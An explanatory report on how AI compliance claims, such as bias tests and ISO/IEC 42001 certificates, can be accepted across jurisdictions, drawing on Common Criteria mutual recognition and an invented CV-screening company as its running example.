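# Making AI Compliance Claims Verifiable Across Borders: Formats, Standards and the Role of AI Safety Institutes

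## Compliance claims and what makes them acceptable in another country

A compliance claim is a statement by the developer or deployer of an AI system that the system, the model inside it or the organisation behind it meets a stated requirement. The requirement can come from a law, a technical standard or a contract. Evidence means whatever the developer offers to support the claim, such as test results, records, arguments or mathematical proofs. Developers sell AI systems across borders, but the rules are mostly national or regional. A developer may therefore have to make separate claims about one system to several authorities, and one authority may give little weight to evidence that another accepts.

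Policy researchers usually discuss this problem as one of interoperability. Faveri, Shank and colleagues (2025) distinguish two kinds in *Aiming for AI Interoperability*, a report for the Montreal research centre CEIMIA. Technical interoperability connects the infrastructure of different systems so that, among other things, data can pass between them. Regulatory interoperability is intentional overlap and consistency between rules, for example when several countries write the same standard into law. A compliance claim usually needs some of both to be accepted abroad.

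### One product in four markets

Pellam, an invented company based in Canada, sells CV-screening software that compares each application with the job description and gives the recruiter a ranked list. The software uses a language model that Pellam rents from a much larger developer. This is a frontier model, meaning a general-purpose model at or near the highest level of capability yet reached. Pellam's customers are employers in the EU, California, the UK and Singapore.

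The EU's AI Act treats employment as a high-risk use, so Pellam, as the provider, will have to show that its screener meets the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. The National Law Review reports that an amendment of July 2026 moved the starting date for these obligations from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Pellam can carry out the assessment itself. Under the European Commission's *Article 43*, in wording that predates the amendment, employment systems go through "internal control", without a notified body (an outside assessor designated by a member state). Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues (2026), staff of the German accreditation body, read the rule the same way in *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act*. Faveri and colleagues write that the EU mandates third-party assessment for high-risk systems, which is true of some products but not of hiring software.

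California places most of the responsibility on the employer. *Civil Rights Council Secures Approval for Regulations to Protect Against Employment Discrimination* (2025) announced rules, in force since October 2025, under which an employer can break the law by using an automated system that harms applicants on grounds such as gender, race or disability. Employers must also keep the system's data for at least four years. If a rejected applicant sues, anti-bias testing or the lack of it is relevant evidence. The regulation, which the law firm Manatt quotes in *California Regulates AI In The Workplace*, also makes relevant the quality, recency and scope of the tests, the results, and the employer's response to them. Pellam's customers will want Pellam to provide all of this information.

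The UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, expects employers that automate hiring decisions to test regularly for biased outputs and to tell candidates about the automation and how to request a human review. According to the ICO's *Automated decisions can streamline the hiring process* (2026), it is also good practice for employers to ask a tool's developers about their own bias testing before buying it. In November 2026 the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) listed the detailed guidance as forthcoming. Singapore's approach is softer for now. TAL's *Fair Hiring First, AI Second* (2025), official guidance on fair employment, tells employers to give the tool only job-related data, leave final decisions to people and record what they decided at each stage. A statute against workplace discrimination should follow by the end of 2027, according to TAL's *Fair Recruitment Practices for Employers in Singapore*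 (2026).

Concerns overlap a good deal across the four places. Bias matters in all of them, and Pellam would prefer to test for it only once.

### Four kinds of claim

Pellam's paperwork for these markets will contain statements of quite different kinds, and each needs its own evidence.

Some claims concern the organisation's processes, such as "Pellam reviews every complaint about bias within ten days and has a named person responsible for the result". An auditor checks such a claim by reading the written procedures, sampling the records and interviewing staff, preferably over a period long enough to show that people follow the procedures when they are not being observed. Even very good evidence of this kind can leave open whether the screener ranks people fairly.

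A claim about a product's conformity covers one version of the system and one set of requirements, such as "version 4.2 of the screener meets the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems". The evidence is technical documentation and test results, checked against each requirement, and it goes out of date quickly. Article 43 requires a new assessment after a substantial modification. For systems that continue learning after sale, changes that the provider determined in advance and documented do not count as substantial modifications. Pellam's supplier may replace the frontier model twice a year, and each time Pellam has to decide whether its own product is still the one it assessed.

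Other claims give a measured result for a capability or a safeguard, such as "On 20,000 test applications, the screener forwarded men and women at rates within two percentage points of each other" or "The underlying model refuses to guess an applicant's religion in 99 of 100 attempts." In the second example, Pellam may be repeating its supplier's figure. The evidence for a measured claim has to include the test data or a description of it, the exact model version and settings, the scoring rule and the uncertainty of the result. Without these, nobody else can repeat the measurement or judge what it covers.

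The last and narrowest kind of claim is that a particular computation took place. Pellam may want to prove, for example, that version 4.2, and no other, processed a particular application on 3 March and produced a particular score. Ordinary logs support such a claim only as far as the reader trusts Pellam not to edit them. Hardware that signs a record of what it ran, or a cryptographic proof, provides stronger evidence. None of this evidence shows that the score was fair, but it can show which version produced the score, and therefore whether the other evidence applies. If version 4.1 rejected an applicant, a bias test on version 4.2 does not show that the applicant was treated fairly.

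### The vocabulary of conformity assessment

Industries that trade in physical goods long ago developed terms for compliance claims and their acceptance abroad. The current international vocabulary is *Conformity assessment* (2020), a standard from ISO and IEC, the two main worldwide standards organisations. It defines conformity assessment as a demonstration that specified requirements are fulfilled. The terms below follow that vocabulary, except for mutual recognition, which has its ordinary trade-policy meaning. The examples are invented.

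| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Self-declaration | The maker states that its own product or organisation conforms | Pellam signs a statement that its screener meets the AI Act's high-risk requirements. |
| Second-party assessment | Someone with a user's interest in the product assesses it | A British supermarket chain runs 2,000 old applications through the screener before buying it. |
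| Third-party assessment | A body independent of the maker, and with no user's interest, assesses it | A laboratory that neither sells nor uses hiring software measures the screener's error rates. |
| Certification | A third party issues a statement that the requirements are met | After an audit, a certification body gives Pellam a certificate for the way it manages AI risks. |
| Accreditation | An authoritative body confirms that an assessor is competent and impartial | A national accreditation body examines the certification body and approves it for audits of AI management. |
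| Mutual recognition | One country agrees to accept assessments made in another, without necessarily having the same rules | The UK and Singapore agree to accept bias-test reports from each other's approved laboratories. |

If Pellam hires an outside consultant to audit it and controls the work, the audit is still a first-party activity. ISO/IEC also count regulators among the bodies that can have a user's interest, because regulators act for the consumers and the public they protect. A government test of an AI model is therefore not automatically a third-party assessment in the ISO sense, even when the government has no tie to the developer.

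ISO/IEC also distinguish verification from validation. Verification confirms a claim about events that have already occurred or results that have already been obtained. Validation confirms that a claim about an intended future use is plausible. An assessor can verify Pellam's test score from last month, but can at most validate the claim that the screener will treat next year's applicants fairly. A foreign authority that receives a certificate ought to know whether the claim was verified or validated.

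The word "attestation" can also cause confusion because it has two meanings. In the ISO vocabulary, it means issuing any statement of conformity. In computer security, and usually in work on verifying AI, it means a signed statement, often produced by hardware, that particular software ran on particular inputs.

### Five conditions for a claim to travel

Suppose a laboratory in California has tested Pellam's screener for bias, and Pellam wants an authority in another country to accept the report. Acceptance requires five things. The two sides must share an understanding of the requirement, a format for the evidence, and methods that give comparable results. The foreign authority must also trust the verifier, and a legal rule must allow it to rely on a result it did not produce.

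The same compliance claim can have different legal effects, even in two US states. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) compares the rules on automated decisions that take effect in California and Colorado on 1 January 2027. Suppose Pellam truthfully states that "a trained recruiter reviews every ranking and can overrule it." California's privacy regulations cover a tool only if it substantially replaces human decision-making. A tool is out of scope if a reviewer understands its output, analyses it together with other relevant information and has the authority to change the decision. Colorado's rules cover a tool if its output plays more than a trivial part in the decision and affects the outcome, even if a person makes the final decision. Pellam's customers would therefore be exempt in California but still covered in Colorado. In British law, the test is whether human involvement is "meaningful".

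Methods have to be comparable because two honest tests of one system can disagree. Say 500 men and 500 women apply, and the screener forwards 100 of each. A tester who compares selection rates finds 20% for both groups. Suppose experienced recruiters judge 120 of the men and 160 of the women to be qualified, including everyone the screener forwarded. A tester who looks only at qualified applicants finds that the screener forwarded 83% of the men and 62.5% of the women, a gap of about 21 points. Both testers can write "bias test completed" on the report, but an authority that needs the second measure can't work it out from the first tester's result.

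Trust in the verifier usually rests on accreditation and, across borders, on agreements between accreditation bodies. This trust is fragile even within one jurisdiction. Jacobs and colleagues note that scholars have criticised the AI Act for entrusting assessments to private bodies contracted by the providers they assess. According to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026), California has joined Connecticut and Virginia in setting up a state-recognised framework for AI audits that includes independent verification organisations. This recognition gives an assessor standing in California but does not oblige a regulator in London or Singapore to trust the assessor.

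Even a trusted verifier is not enough if the law does not provide for accepting its results. ISO/IEC point out that a statement of conformity provides no legal guarantee by itself. Under the AI Act rule set out in the European Commission's *Article 39*, assessment bodies from outside the EU may do the work of notified bodies if the EU has concluded an agreement with their country and they meet the Act's requirements or an equivalent level. The accompanying recital, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 39*, links this rule to the EU's commitments under the World Trade Organization's agreement on technical barriers to trade. The rule is of little use to Pellam because hiring software needs no notified body, so there is no outside assessor whose work the EU could recognise. The declaration Pellam signs for the EU gives an authority elsewhere only the seller's own claim and the file supporting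 it.

The governance index *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) also separates trust from legal acceptance. One criterion is whether a country's accreditation body has signed an international recognition arrangement, and another is whether the country has compliance-review or market-access arrangements that cover cross-border AI services. A country can meet either without the other. Private buyers have more freedom. For example, a Singaporean employer can accept a Californian test report by contract without waiting for a treaty.

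That leaves the format, which attracts a lot of technical effort, probably because engineers can build one without new legislation. *Position: AI Governance Needs ISO-like Interoperability Protocols, Not Just Laws* (2026) argues that laws alone cannot make developers apply requirements consistently across systems and countries, and calls for standards that are open, modular and cheap to implement. The argument is reasonable but incomplete. If Pellam's report is a structured file, an authority's software can find the model version, date and score without anyone retyping them, and Pellam can update one file for four markets.

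When the authority's software reads a field called "bias test" with the value "passed", the authority still does not know whether the tester meant selection rates or qualified applicants. If the format also has a field for the method, the authority can see which one the tester used, but its own law may not accept that method. A digital signature on the file would show who sent it and that nobody altered it on the way, but not that the sender is competent. No file can give the authority a legal power it lacks. A common format therefore meets only one of the five conditions, though it makes the other four easier to check. *Position* itself treats laws as indispensable for setting thresholds and giving authorities the power to enforce them.

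### The price of repeating the work, and reasons to repeat it

If other countries don't accept a company's compliance claims, it may have to repeat the same tests in each market. If Pellam releases six versions a year and each of its four markets insists on a separate test of every version, it pays for 24 tests where six might have been enough. A large competitor can absorb that cost more easily. Faveri and colleagues make the same point about mobile phones in the 1990s and early 2000s, when two incompatible network standards suited rich companies such as Nokia and Qualcomm and shut out small manufacturers that could not afford to support both. They also cite a finding by the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation that effective digital trade rules increase the relevant trade flows by between 11% and 44% in successive years. That figure covers digital trade in general and does not measure the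 cost of repeating a bias test.

The EU has tried to limit duplication inside its own borders. Jacobs and colleagues trace the effort to a 2020 white paper in which the Commission anticipated that a product containing AI might face two assessments, one for the product and one for the AI, and proposed to make the AI assessment part of the product assessment. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) goes further by allowing the Commission to limit particular AI Act requirements where a product sector's own law already gives equivalent protection. Both solutions depend on a legislature that can change both sets of rules, which Pellam's four markets do not have in common.

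States also have good reasons to run their own checks. A test on Californian CVs may reveal little about how the screener treats Singaporean names, schools and career paths. Countries may weigh fairness, privacy and security differently, and a foreign assessor applies its own country's weighting. If every country relies on one laboratory, a mistake there affects them all. A regulator can also find problems by checking for itself. When the ICO audited several providers and developers of AI recruitment tools in 2024, it made almost 300 recommendations.

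How much a state has to repeat depends on the kind of claim. With suitable software, an authority can check a cryptographic proof of a computation without redoing the computation. It can rerun part of a bias test on local applications if Pellam provides the protocol and access to the right version. An audit of how Pellam runs its business is much harder to repeat in part, because the auditor's judgement rests on interviews and records that a foreign auditor would have to go through again.

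## Common Criteria: how countries came to accept each other's security certificates

Governments faced a version of Pellam's problem long before anyone sold AI hiring software. A ministry that buys a firewall cannot inspect its internals and has to rely on somebody else's assessment. *Defining Security Requirements with the Common Criteria* (2022) recounts how the United States, Canada and a group of European countries merged their separate criteria for such assessments into the Common Criteria. The merged criteria are now an international standard, ISO/IEC 15408. In 1999 governments ratified the first version of the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement (CCRA), under which members accept certificates from one another's national schemes.

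### What a certificate covers

The vendor starts by writing a security target, which identifies the product, lists the vendor's security claims and draws a boundary around the parts the laboratory will examine. The boundary can leave out a lot. Patel (2026), drawing on experience as an evaluator at a US laboratory, gives the example in *SoK* of a vendor that relies on the customer's own directory service to handle logins. The laboratory then assumes that logging in works and never tests it. If Pellam wrote a security target for its CV screener, it could put the rented language model outside the boundary. The certificate would then cover the user accounts and the encrypted storage, but not the ranking.

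A protection profile sets out security requirements for a category of products, such as firewalls or smartcards, regardless of their design. A vendor can claim conformance to a profile in its security target, which lets buyers compare products against the same requirements. Without a profile, the vendor chooses which security claims to make, and the laboratory checks only those claims.

Common Criteria also defines seven evaluation assurance levels, from EAL1 to EAL7. Each step up requires more detailed documentation and more demanding methods of assessment, according to *Design Dimensions for Software Certification* (2019). The level measures how closely the laboratory examined the product, so a product with few security functions can still have a high level. A plus sign, as in EAL4+, means that the vendor added individual requirements beyond those in the level, for example on how it fixes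 reported flaws. The US scheme has dropped the levels and evaluates every product in a category against the same profile, with no requirements added or left out.

### One database, from the laboratory to a foreign buyer

In September 2023 Spain certified one build of Microsoft's database software SQL Server 2022 at EAL4+, according to the Common Criteria Portal's *Certified Products* (2024), the arrangement's official list. Patel describes how such a certificate is produced. The vendor writes the security target and prepares the evidence. An accredited laboratory installs the product following the vendor's instructions, because the certificate will apply only to the configuration they produce. It then runs the tests, looks for vulnerabilities and records its findings in an evaluation technical report.

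The report goes to the national certification body, which reviews the laboratory's work and issues the certificate. The Common Criteria Portal's *Members of the CCRA* shows that Spain's certification body is an office of the National Cryptologic Centre, which belongs to the intelligence service. The certification body publishes the security target and a certification report, but the laboratory's full technical report stays confidential.

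Suppose a ministry in Japan wants to buy the database. Japan belongs to the arrangement, so the ministry can accept the Spanish certificate without a new evaluation, though it may have to do so at a lower level. When a certificate claims EAL3 or higher without a jointly written profile, members treat it as EAL2. The ministry also has to check the build number. In May 2024 Spain certified a later build of SQL Server 2022, this time at EAL2+, and neither certificate covers the builds in between.

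### Who issues, who accepts and who may refuse

In January 2026 the Common Criteria Portal listed 36 members. Eighteen run schemes that issue certificates, among them the United States, Japan, South Korea, India, France and Germany. The other eighteen, including the UK, Israel, Indonesia and Ukraine, only accept them. Government bodies run most of the issuing schemes, but a private company, TrustCB, operates the Dutch one. Countries can change roles. According to the Portal's *News and Events*, Singapore left in 2015 because it could not staff its programme properly, came back the next year as an accepting member and has issued certificates since 2019.

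Before other countries rely on its certificates, an issuing scheme has to pass a peer assessment known as shadow certification. Under the operating procedures of the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement (2004), a visiting team first studies the scheme's documents and then spends two weeks on site. During the visit, it reviews at least two of the scheme's evaluations and can interview the certifiers responsible.

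A member may still refuse a certificate if recognising it would conflict with its own law, particularly when the product will protect classified information. An early agreement among European states, SOG-IS (1999), contains a similar exception but limits the refusal to the specific use. A country could therefore reject a foreign-certified firewall for its military network and still have to recognise the same certificate when its tax office buys the firewall.

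### Why the members narrowed recognition in 2014

Members originally recognised each other's certificates up to EAL4, according to the consultancy Corsec's *Updates from ICCC Include CCRA Revisions*. In September 2014 all 26 governments then in the arrangement ratified a revision that, after a three-year transition, limited recognition to EAL1, EAL2 and certificates based on a "collaborative" protection profile, which may draw on requirements up to EAL4. Germany's certification body now adds text to the arrangement's logo on its certificates to show whether and how recognition applies, according to BSI's *Recognition of CC (Common Criteria) certificates in the context of the CCRA*.

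The members' stated aim in narrowing recognition was to raise the general security of certified products without making them more expensive or delaying their release. They also wanted results that were "comparable" and "reproducible". Under the old rules, two laboratories could both work faithfully at EAL4 and still test different things, because two vendors had written different security targets. A collaborative profile sets both the requirements and the tests. Governments, vendors and laboratories write it jointly, in a group that the arrangement's management committee must endorse.

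Cost mattered too. Dag Ströman, the Swedish official who chaired that committee, warned that vendors might otherwise have to certify a product several times against similar national requirements. The members set out their plan in September 2012, but the first collaborative profiles did not appear until February 2015, even though they covered drive encryption, network devices and firewalls, which were fairly mature products.

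Many vendors still pay for more assurance than the arrangement recognises. In July 2025 the Common Criteria Portal's *Certified Products List* contained 1,794 current certificates, 999 of them at EAL3 or higher, and 4,519 archived ones. Countries use the standard in two quite different ways, as the figures by country show.

| Issuing country | Current certificates | At EAL5 to EAL7 | No assurance level |
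|---|---|---|---|
| France | 407 | 282 | 0 |
| Netherlands | 300 | 142 | 0 |
| Germany | 252 | 76 | 1 |
| United States | 186 | 0 | 186 |
| Japan | 146 | 0 | 97 |
| Canada | 139 | 0 | 102 |
| Twelve other issuing members | 364 | 19 | 87 |
| Total | 1,794 | 519 | 473 |

France, the Netherlands and Germany issued 500 of the 519 certificates at the top three levels. The US, Canada and Japan issued none at those levels and mostly certify products without assigning a level.

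### Deeper recognition in Europe

This is partly because some European states accept higher levels of certification from each other than the worldwide arrangement requires. Their agreement is called SOG-IS, after the group of senior officials behind it. Members generally accept certificates up to EAL4, and higher in certain technical domains covered in an annex to the 2010 version of the agreement, SOG-IS (2010). The best-known domain is smartcards, the chips in passports and bank cards. Smartcards and related chips make up 708 of the 1,794 current certificates, and *Chain of trust* (2024) found that 97% of certified smartcards were at EAL4 or above. For this one kind of product, a few countries with specialised laboratories have been willing to rely on each other's testing against difficult hardware attacks, which the wider membership of the worldwide arrangement has never agreed to do.

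The EU has since turned this cooperation into law. Its scheme, the EUCC, is voluntary for vendors and builds on the SOG-IS framework, which 17 member states already used, according to *EU Cybersecurity Certification Scheme on Common Criteria (EUCC)*, a page by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. All member states must recognise an EUCC certificate, whether or not they took part in SOG-IS. A country outside the EU needs a separate agreement.

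*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/482* (European Commission, 2024) sets two levels of certificate for the EUCC, "substantial" and "high", depending on how thoroughly the laboratory searched for exploitable weaknesses. That search has five grades, and for the top two the laboratory normally has to use methods already agreed for a technical domain or a listed protection profile. The EU follows much the same principle as the 2014 revision, in that members agree on more of the method beforehand when a certificate is supposed to prove more. The EUCC does not let vendors assess themselves, and it has its own peer assessment of certification bodies.

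### The arguments over mutual recognition

The main argument for recognition is that it saves money and time. Patel estimates that a typical evaluation costs hundreds of thousands of dollars and takes months to years, so vendors want to avoid repeating it in every country. Governments save as well. The UK stopped issuing certificates in 2019, citing weak demand and the declining relevance of product evaluation to its wider cybersecurity work, but British buyers can still rely on certificates from elsewhere because the UK stayed in the arrangement.

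Critics reply that a certificate's reliability depends on the laboratory, and that laboratories differ in ways that are sometimes hard to see from outside. Patel describes a test in which the evaluator enters a wrong password over an encrypted connection and the device refuses it. The recording shows that the connection closed but not why, so the evidence depends partly on the evaluator's notes. A foreign authority does not normally see those notes, because the full technical report is confidential. Collaborative profiles reduce this problem by prescribing the tests, but they can't make every evaluator equally careful.

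Vendors also choose and pay the laboratory, and they can choose the country. Microsoft certified SQL Server 2017 in Germany, then went to Spain for the 2019 and 2022 versions. The move may have had an innocent reason, such as a lower price or a shorter queue, and nothing in the list suggests that Spain was more lenient. Still, laboratories have a real incentive to please vendors, and economists have long argued that this favours laboratories that ask few questions. Under the arrangement, the national body reviews each evaluation, and other members review the national body. The second check looks rather weak, because two evaluations are a small sample from a scheme such as the French one, which has over 400 current certificates, and the scheme knows in advance when reviewers will visit.

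Critics can also point to serious flaws that researchers have found in products with high assurance levels. One team defeated a certified PIN-entry device by cutting a small hole in the case and hooking a paperclip onto an internal line. These cases count against certification in general more than against recognition, since a second national laboratory might have missed the same flaw. However, recognition does lead other countries to accept a mistaken certificate.

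The worry about national control has had the most practical effect. Besides the exception for classified information, states keep control through purchasing, because members promise to recognise a certificate but not to buy the product. For its national security systems, the US requires certification against profiles published by its own scheme. A Spanish EAL4+ certificate that claims no such profile therefore does not qualify a database for those systems, however good the evaluation was. Leaving purchasing decisions to states makes the arrangement easier to join but less valuable to vendors.

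### How far the analogy holds for AI

A Common Criteria certificate covers one fixed version of a product. The EUCC text of January 2025 requires products sold under a certificate to be "strictly identical" to the certified one. If its supplier replaces the model twice a year, Pellam could wait twelve months for an evaluation and receive a certificate for a version it had already withdrawn. Validity periods are longer still. sec-certs' *Common Criteria*, a research database, lists a two-year US certificate for Juniper network software and a five-year French one for chip software, both dated 1 June 2026.

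Ordinary software also changes after certification, and so does knowledge about it. In an interview in *Security certification is a snapshot, and buyers read too much into it* (Zorz, 2026), Mariia Bakhtina of Masaryk University reports an analysis of vulnerabilities that researchers had matched to certified products. Excluding smartcards, about six in ten became public after the certification date. Certification bodies have procedures for extending a certificate to a changed product, and a draft described in *EU* (Product Compliance Institute, 2025) would amend the EU's rules on this and on certifying whole product series. Such procedures work best when the vendor can show which parts of the product are unchanged. A patch may change only forty lines of a firewall's code, but retraining a language model can shift its behaviour on any input, so Pellam could not easily show that last year's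 bias test still applied.

The treatment of layered products carries over better to AI. A bank card may combine a chip from one company with software from another, and each can have its own certificate. Under the EUCC, the laboratory that evaluated the chip has to share relevant information with the laboratory that evaluates the finished card. According to *Chain of trust*, the German and Dutch schemes also require the oldest certificate in such a chain to be re-evaluated every 18 months. An equivalent information-sharing rule for AI would let Pellam's assessor see how the underlying model was tested.

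Test methods are the larger obstacle. To check which encryption methods a network device accepts, an evaluator offers them one at a time and compares the device's responses with the security target, so two competent laboratories should get the same result. The two bias tests of Pellam's screener gave different results even though both were honest, and government institutes are still working out how closely their tests of frontier models agree. Patel lists AI-enabled products among the unsolved problems of the Common Criteria.

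Mutual recognition may still be possible for narrower claims. Security laboratories already examine questions much like whether outsiders can reach a model's weights, or whether an administrator can alter the screener's logs unnoticed. Countries could plausibly accept each other's results on these questions first. A profile for fairness in hiring software would take longer to draft, but the delay would not make it useless, because a profile describes a category of products and can outlast any one model. Its drafters would first have to choose between the two bias tests, however, and that choice depends on what each country's law means by discrimination.

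## ISO/IEC 42001 certificates and the accreditation behind them

Pellam can also seek a certificate for how it manages its AI work, which would not lapse every time the software changes. ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system (the policies, responsibilities and procedures through which an organisation controls the AI it develops or uses). Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic hold certificates against it. Agreements between the bodies that supervise certifiers allow these certificates to be recognised across borders without a treaty between governments.

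### How ISO and IEC write AI standards

ISO and IEC develop AI standards through a joint subcommittee, SC 42, which first met in 2018. Its members are national standards bodies, such as ANSI for the United States, and each has one vote. ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *SC 42 Business Plan 2025* (2025) reports 49 voting members, 26 observers and more than 800 individual experts. By September 2025 the subcommittee had published 40 documents and was working on another 61.

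According to ISO, at least five voting members must support a proposal for a standard by nominating experts. A working group then writes the text, with its members acting as independent experts rather than representing their countries. The subcommittee comments on the draft until it reaches consensus. National bodies then vote twice, over three months on the draft standard and over two months on the final draft. Each time, two-thirds of the subcommittee's voting members must be in favour, and no more than a quarter of all votes cast may be negative. In a committee of 49, 13 noes would stop a draft if no other country voted. The default schedule allows up to three years from start to publication, and an accelerated one allows two.

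### What ISO/IEC 42001 requires

The standard shares its structure with older management standards, such as ISO 9001 for quality and ISO/IEC 27001 for information security. An organisation must adopt an AI policy, assign responsibilities, assess its risks and consider how its systems could affect individuals and society. It must also audit itself, have senior management review the results and correct what went wrong.

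An annex lists 38 controls, for example on data quality, the records kept over a system's life and dealings with suppliers. The organisation compares this list with its own risks and writes a statement of applicability, which names the controls it needs and justifies leaving out the rest. Google Cloud's *ISO/IEC 42001* notes that the standard does not mandate specific AI controls. The standard also doesn't set a maximum error rate or choose a measure of fairness. Pellam decides which risks it will accept, and the auditor checks that it has reasons and acts on them. Pellam can get its certificate without following SC 42's separate guidance on treating bias in machine learning.

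### How the audit runs

Pellam first has to say what the certificate will cover. Its scope statement might read: "The AI management system for the design, development and support of the Pellam screener, in the role of AI provider, at the Toronto office." If Pellam is also piloting an interview chatbot, it can leave the chatbot out of the statement, much as a vendor can define a narrow scope in a Common Criteria security target.

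In the first stage of the audit, the auditor mostly reads documents, checking that the scope, risk assessments and statement of applicability exist and fit together, and that Pellam is ready for a full audit. In the second stage, the auditor checks whether staff do what the documents describe. Suppose Pellam promises to review every complaint about bias within ten days. The auditor picks 15 complaints from the past year and finds that three took longer. This is a nonconformity, and Pellam has to find the cause and fix it. If a nonconformity is major, the certifier must verify the correction before it issues a certificate. Someone who took no part in the audit makes the final decision on certification.

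Certificates last three years, with a surveillance audit each year, according to Salesforce's *ISO 42001:2023*. A surveillance audit usually covers only part of the management system. A recertification audit covers the whole system again before the certificate expires.

### Who checks the certifier

Certifiers of any management system work under ISO/IEC 17021-1, which requires them to be impartial and competent. ISO/IEC 42006 adds rules for AI. Its final draft (ISO/IEC, 2025) barred certifiers from advising their 42001 clients on managing AI, information security, data protection or risk. A certifier may point out a weakness during an audit, but it may not recommend a specific solution or carry out a client's internal audits, even under another name. The draft also required certifiers to have insurance in proportion to their clients' turnover, and audit teams whose members together understand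 both the technology and its use. Pellam's audit team would need to understand both language processing and recruitment.

iTeh Standards' catalogue entry, *ISO/IEC 42006:2025* (2025), lists these AI-specific rules for auditors as due on 28 February 2025 and published in early July. By then Amazon's cloud business AWS, Anthropic and Microsoft all had certificates, so their first audits took place before ISO and IEC had published the rules.

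A national accreditation body examines the certifier in turn, and ISO/IEC (2025) offer the published version of 42006 as a basis for this examination. According to Anthropic (2025), the US accreditation body ANAB accredited Schellman, which then certified Anthropic. For its Copilot assistant, Microsoft used Mastermind, a certifier accredited by the International Accreditation Service. Three bodies have accredited the British certifier BSI (unrelated to the German security agency also called BSI) for 42001.

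Accreditation bodies check one another through peer evaluation, using ISO/IEC 17011. Until the end of 2025, the International Accreditation Forum (IAF) ran the resulting recognition agreements for certification, and the International Laboratory Accreditation Cooperation (ILAC) ran those for testing and inspection. Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated (2026), a non-profit society registered in New Zealand, replaced both on 1 January 2026 and now runs a single recognition arrangement. Six regional groups still support the peer evaluations. Accreditations issued under the old agreements are still recognised, and SAC, Singapore's accreditation body, confirms that the IAF and ILAC marks remain valid until the new organisation has fully adopted its own.

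For Pellam, this means Singapore's accreditation body should treat its certificate as equivalent to one issued under its own supervision, provided that Canada's accreditation body has approved Pellam's certifier for 42001 and is part of the arrangement for that kind of certification. AWS's *ISO/IEC 42001:2023*, which still refers to the IAF, goes a little further, describing Schellman's certificates as recognised in every country with an IAF member. A buyer could easily misread this as meaning that regulators must accept the certificates. The arrangement's members are accreditation bodies, and a regulator can ignore a certificate unless its own law refers to it. Under the Common Criteria arrangement, by contrast, governments themselves promised to recognise certificates. The new organisation encourages regulators to write its arrangement into their laws, but the EU has ordered a separate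 quality management standard for the AI Act, so a 42001 certificate gives Pellam no presumption of conformity there.

### What AI developers have had certified

The scope statement matters more than the company name on the certificate. *ServiceNow achieves ISO certification for its AI management system* (Elmer, 2025) reproduces almost all of ServiceNow's scope statement, including the version and date of the statement of applicability. *AWS successfully completed its first surveillance audit for ISO 42001:2023* (Patil) and Microsoft's *ISO/IEC 42001:2023 overview* give only a list of products. Microsoft has since widened its scope, according to Help Net Security's *Microsoft's Copilot trust test*.

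| Developer | Stated scope | Source |
|---|---|---|
| AWS | Amazon Bedrock, Q Business, Textract and Transcribe | Patil |
| Google | Google Cloud Platform, Google Workspace and the Gemini app | Google Cloud |
| Microsoft | Microsoft 365 Copilot and Copilot Chat, with Copilot Studio added in 2026 | Microsoft; Help Net Security |
| Salesforce | Salesforce AI Platform, Agentforce and Slack AI | Salesforce |
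| ServiceNow | The management system supporting ServiceNow AI, in the roles of AI producer and AI provider | Elmer |

Almost every entry is a product or a platform, and none is a named version of a model. Microsoft has another certification for Azure AI Foundry Models, its model catalogue for developers, and for Security Copilot.

The scope of a certificate can be hard to learn from public summaries, as Anthropic's case shows. Its January 2025 announcement describes a certified AI management system without naming products. A later help page lists the certificate in an article about commercial products, such as Claude for Work and the API, and deals with consumer products elsewhere. Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Anthropic, PBC* (2025) gives no scope. A buyer who wants to know whether the certificate covers the training of new models has to get the certificate itself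 through Anthropic's trust centre.

OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026), updated in July, lists security and privacy audits, including ISO/IEC 27001, but not ISO/IEC 42001. OpenAI may still hold a 42001 certificate, and the omission is not evidence that it manages AI risks worse than the companies in the table.

### What a foreign buyer can infer

Suppose Pellam passes its audit and sends the certificate to an employer in Singapore. The employer can infer that an outside auditor read Pellam's procedures, interviewed its staff and compared a sample of records with what Pellam had promised. It can also expect the auditor to return within a year. It can look up the certifier to confirm that the accreditation covers 42001 and not only another field, such as information security.

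The employer can't infer from the certificate that the screener is fair. Suppose Pellam's written procedure compares only the overall rates at which the screener forwards men and women, and so misses the gap among qualified applicants. The auditor would find that Pellam had documented the test, run it on schedule and got results within its own limit. A good auditor might ask why Pellam chose that measure, but the standard does not require a different one.

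Certifiers state this limit explicitly. A-LIGN's *Certificate of Registration* (2025), issued to the software company Automation Anywhere, prohibits any implication that the company's products, processes or services are certified, and bars the company from putting the certification mark on its products. The certificate gives the number and date of the statement of applicability but not its contents, so a buyer who sees only the certificate doesn't know which controls the company left out. The Singaporean employer should ask Pellam for its own statement of applicability and, separately, for the bias test on the version it is about to buy.

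Pellam also does not inherit a certificate from the developer whose model it rents. AWS tells customers that they are not "automatically certified by association", although its certificate may make their own audit easier. Microsoft likewise tells customers to hire an assessor for their own controls.

Because the certificate covers procedures, it can remain valid through model changes that would invalidate a product certificate. Microsoft 365 Copilot first received its certificate in March 2025 and passed again in 2026 with no findings. Help Net Security reports that, in between, GPT-5 had become the default model and customers could also choose Anthropic's Claude. Pellam could therefore keep its certificate while its supplier replaced the model twice a year, as long as Pellam followed its procedures for each change. However, a buyer would learn almost nothing from the certificate about how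 the new model behaves.

Certification could eventually cover AI products. A 42001 certificate can already serve as one component of a product certification scheme, which avoids auditing the same procedures twice. SC 42 has set up a joint group with ISO's committee on conformity assessment to work on schemes for AI systems.

### The case for international standards and the complaints about them

Business groups want governments to rely on standards like 42001 instead of writing their own technical rules. The International Chamber of Commerce's *AI governance and standards* (2025) argues that national requirements raise compliance costs for companies of every size, and that a shared standard can provide a common method even where laws differ. The argument is strongest for procedures. Pellam needs to record complaints and assess suppliers in all four of its markets, and it gains nothing from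 doing so in four different ways. The argument is weaker for fairness, because a common standard could not give Pellam one bias threshold for countries whose laws define discrimination differently.

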